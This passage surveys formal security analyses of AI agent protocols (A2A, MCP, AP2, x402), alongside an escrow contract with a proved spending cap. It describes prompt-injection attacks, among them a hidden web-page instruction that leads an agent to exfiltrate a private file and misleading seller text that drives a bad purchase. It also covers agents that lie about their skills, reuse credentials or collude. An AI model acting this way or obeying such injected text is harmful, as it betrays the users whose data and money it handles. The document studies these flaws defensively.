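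Albayaydh and Zhao, whose auction experiment appeared earlier, also studied bargaining over A2A and MCP. They specified the permitted types of message, such as offer, counter-offer and acceptance, and the order in which agents take turns. A program between the agents checks each message before delivering it. It can stop an offer made out of turn, for example, but it proves nothing about all possible negotiations.

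The two models tested reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of trials without a set structure, and in every trial with one. The message checks also made the outcomes more consistent. A first analysis had exaggerated the small gain in agreements because the software misread some successful negotiations as failures. In a third task, three agents had to divide goods fairly, and only 4.2% of trials succeeded. An agent can also follow every rule of bargaining and still agree to pay too much.

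### What analyses of A2A and MCP have found

Researchers have long analysed secure communication with specialised provers such as Tamarin and ProVerif. A Tamarin user writes rules for the steps each participant can take and states security properties as logical formulas. The usual *Dolev–Yao attacker* controls the network and can read, block, replay and construct messages, but cannot break the cryptography. In *MASTA*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that Tamarin has exposed attacks on contactless payments and 5G. They also warn that Tamarin can produce a vacuous proof if the modelled protocol can never run.

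*Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025) suggested adapting these provers to MCP and described formal verification there as "largely open". *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) has since applied Tamarin to a known attack in which someone takes over another user's MCP session. Tamarin reproduced both forms of the attack, in which the attacker either injects messages into a shared queue or impersonates another session. Both work because the server in the model accepts any request with a matching session identifier, without checking whether the sender is allowed to use that session. The analysis covers only this attack, not MCP as a whole. No Tamarin or ProVerif analysis of A2A, or of the payment standards AP2 and x402, appears to have been published.

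Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, chose not to use ProVerif for A2A because they were interested in a different attacker. Theirs is a legitimate participant who obeys every rule in version 1.0.0 of the standard and turns on every optional safeguard. They found 11 flaws that such a participant could exploit, including these:

- A conversation has an identifier, but the standard does not tie it to the client that created it. Another client that learns the identifier can add a task to the conversation and receive an answer based on its private contents.
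- If a user's agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, the user's identity is not passed along. A request for credentials then comes back without showing which agent needs them, and a dishonest agent in the middle can keep and reuse them.
- An agent can advertise skills it does not have. A signature on its description shows who published the description, but not whether it is true.

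The researchers modelled these three flaws in TLA+ or Alloy, a similar language with its own search tool. Each model produced a counterexample with A2A's existing protections, but none after the researchers added their proposed fix. Another of the 11 flaws is a deadlock, in which agents delegate to one another in a circle.

Language models did much of the analysis. They turned the standard into a 37-state model and proposed attacks, 16 of which passed the automatic checks. The researchers then rejected four and found one duplicate. Given only the text of the standard, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks, none of which passed the checks.

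In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied MCP, A2A and three other standards. They gave the Dolev–Yao attacker extra powers, such as hiding instructions in a web page and passing on more authority than an agent received. The model checker TLC explored runs of up to 12 operations in small models. Of 55 combinations of standard and property, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 did not apply. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures.

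Many failures involve protections that a standard does not include. A2A, for example, does not limit how much authority an agent can pass on. Other failures break a standard's own rules. Zheng and colleagues report that MCP requires servers to sanitize tool output, but its reference software let all five of their malicious test inputs through unchanged.

A2A passed the check on whether agents' capabilities are attested, even though Lotfi and colleagues showed that an agent can lie about its skills. Both results can be true, because a check can require a description to be signed without requiring it to be accurate.

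Zheng and colleagues also combined the standards in eight pairings, and 30 of 43 security properties failed. They describe a real attack pattern in which a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction, reads a private file with one tool and sends the contents to the attacker with another. Each tool works as designed, and no standard makes anyone responsible for preventing the combination. The properties that passed were checked only in small models, so the results do not prove that they hold for systems of every size.

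### Payment standards

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is Google's standard for showing that a user has authorised a purchase. x402 lets a program pay for something it requests over the web. *RAILS* (2026) points out that neither determines whether the seller has done what it promised.

In AP2, the authorisation is a signed record called a *mandate*. A user who will be absent signs an open mandate with limits, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular purchase. The merchant and the payment provider check that the signatures are valid, the purchase is within the limits and the payment belongs to that checkout.

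Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond the Mandate* that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read before buying. Suppose a user lets her agent spend up to $120 on running shoes, and misleading text on a seller's page persuades it to buy a poor pair for $119. The signatures are valid and the price is within the limit, but she would not have wanted these shoes.

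The researchers assumed that attackers cannot forge signatures and that the software follows AP2's rules. They still identified 48 threats to version 0.2, eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system. Their systematic search for threats does not prove that the list is complete.

Earlier work found that attackers could replay AP2 mandates or use them in the wrong context. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes a runtime monitor to stop this, but the monitor is part of the trusted base, so the design offers no protection if someone compromises the monitor. For x402, *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports experiments in which the buyer either got a service without paying or paid and got nothing.

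### An escrow with a spending cap

A contract can limit the damage from such failures however the agent makes decisions. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes refundable payments for goods that arrive later, with each authorisation tied to a specific offer and expiry time. The simpler contract below could handle the earlier example, in which one agent buys a dataset from another for $500. The buyer deposits ether when she deploys the contract and caps what her agent can spend. Only her agent can start or confirm a purchase.

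```solidity
contract CappedEscrow {
    struct Deal { address seller; uint price; uint deadline; bool active; }

    address buyer;
    address agent;
    uint cap;
    uint paid;      // total paid to sellers
    uint locked;    // total held for active deals
    Deal[] deals;

    constructor(address a, uint c) payable {
        buyer = msg.sender;
        agent = a;
        cap = c;
    }

    function start(address seller, uint price, uint deadline) public {
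        require(msg.sender == agent);
        require(paid + locked + price <= cap);
        require(locked + price <= address(this).balance);
        locked += price;
        deals.push(Deal(seller, price, deadline, true));
    }

    function confirm(uint i) public {
        require(msg.sender == agent && deals[i].active);
        deals[i].active = false;
        locked -= deals[i].price;
        paid += deals[i].price;
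        pay(deals[i].seller, deals[i].price);
    }

    function cancel(uint i) public {
        require(deals[i].active && block.timestamp > deals[i].deadline);
        deals[i].active = false;
        locked -= deals[i].price;
    }

    function withdraw() public {
        require(msg.sender == buyer);
        pay(buyer, address(this).balance - locked);
    }

    function pay(address to, uint amount) private {
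        (bool ok, ) = to.call{value: amount}("");
        require(ok);
    }
}
```

Let D be the buyer's deposit, W the total she has withdrawn and B the contract's current balance. She can withdraw B − locked at any time. The agent could set a deadline a century away, so the safest approach is to count locked money as lost too:

loss = D − W − (B − locked)

Every unit of the deposit is still in the contract, back with the buyer or paid to a seller, so D = B + W + paid. Substituting this gives

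loss = paid + locked

The remaining step is to prove that paid + locked ≤ cap in every reachable state. The proof also needs locked ≤ B, because otherwise `withdraw` would revert.

- At deployment, `paid` and `locked` are both zero.
- `start` increases `locked` only after checking both limits.
- `confirm` moves the price from `locked` to `paid`, which leaves their sum unchanged. The balance falls by the same amount as `locked`.
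- `cancel` only lowers `locked`.
- `withdraw` changes neither total and leaves exactly the locked amount in the contract.
- A call that reverts changes nothing.

By induction, the buyer's loss cannot exceed the cap. Paying someone can run the recipient's code, but the contract updates its records first, so both invariants hold when that code starts. Curve's pool lacked this protection when it paid out during a redemption. If someone forces extra ether into the contract, the buyer can withdraw that too, which can only reduce her loss.

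Suppose she deposits 2,000 units and sets a cap of 1,000. Her agent buys the dataset for 500 and then tries to start a purchase for 600. The total would be 1,100, so the call reverts. Even if an attacker takes complete control of the agent, she can recover at least 1,000 units.

The proof counts units of ether, so it does not cover a fall in ether's price. It also leaves out gas fees and assumes that the buyer's own key is safe and that the agent cannot reach her other accounts. If she gives the agent two such contracts, each with a cap of 1,000, she could lose 2,000.

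### Budgets that agents pass on

An agent may hire other agents, and if it gives each of three helpers a copy of its permission to spend $1,000, they could spend $3,000 in total. *L3M* (2026) has a Lean proof that rules this out when a parent agent divides its budget. After a successful division,

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's original limit)

A parent with $1,000 that gives its children $300 and $400 therefore has at most $300 left. The theorem covers the division of the budget but not what a plugin then does.

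*Token Budgets* (2026) proves by similar reasoning that spending cannot exceed a cap, because each charge reduces an allowance that no operation can increase. The paper describes its proof as "integer bookkeeping".

The bookkeeping is harder when agents run on several machines that can crash or repeat a request. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) gives inductive proofs for a mathematical model of such a system and TLA+ searches of small cases. According to the paper, these do not prove that the database keeps its records safely. They also do not cover a real system in which, for example, a background process retries a payment without going through the gateway that enforces the rules.

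*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proves a more general theorem in Lean about components arranged in a hierarchy. Each component can refuse a proposed joint step, and the component above them allows the step only if it satisfies their shared rules. For instance, if two agents share a budget of 10 and one has spent 6, a rule against exceeding the budget would block the other from spending 5. The theorem shows that if every level enforces its rules, the whole hierarchy meets the specification at the top. Gopinath notes that someone still has to prove that a real system and its outside effects match the model.

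He also argues that limits alone are not enough, because a system that refuses every useful task never breaks them. An escrow contract that never paid anyone would keep the buyer's loss below any cap. A full specification also has to state what the system must be able to do, for example that the agent can complete an honest purchase within the budget.

### What the escrow leaves unproved

The escrow contract cannot inspect the dataset. It can detect only that the buyer's agent called `confirm`. The agents could agree on a fingerprint of the file in advance and have the contract check it, but a match would show only that the seller sent the agreed file, whose data could still be wrong.

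The cap does not protect the seller. A dishonest buyer's agent could take the dataset and never confirm. After the deadline, anyone could cancel the deal and return the money to the buyer. If the contract instead paid the seller by default, the buyer would bear the risk of a missing or useless dataset.

The buyer can still lose everything up to the cap if the seller lies about the data or hides an instruction in a message that makes the agent confirm too early. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) has 139 Lean theorems about checking an agent's authority when its action takes effect, but it states that these theorems do not prove anything about the agent's intent.

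The contract also cannot detect collusion and would process the resulting purchases like any others. The buyer's agent could repeatedly buy worthless files from an accomplice, or several sellers' agents could agree to charge more than they would in competition. The cap does not cover other kinds of harm to the buyer, for example if her agent sends confidential documents to a seller while explaining what data it needs.
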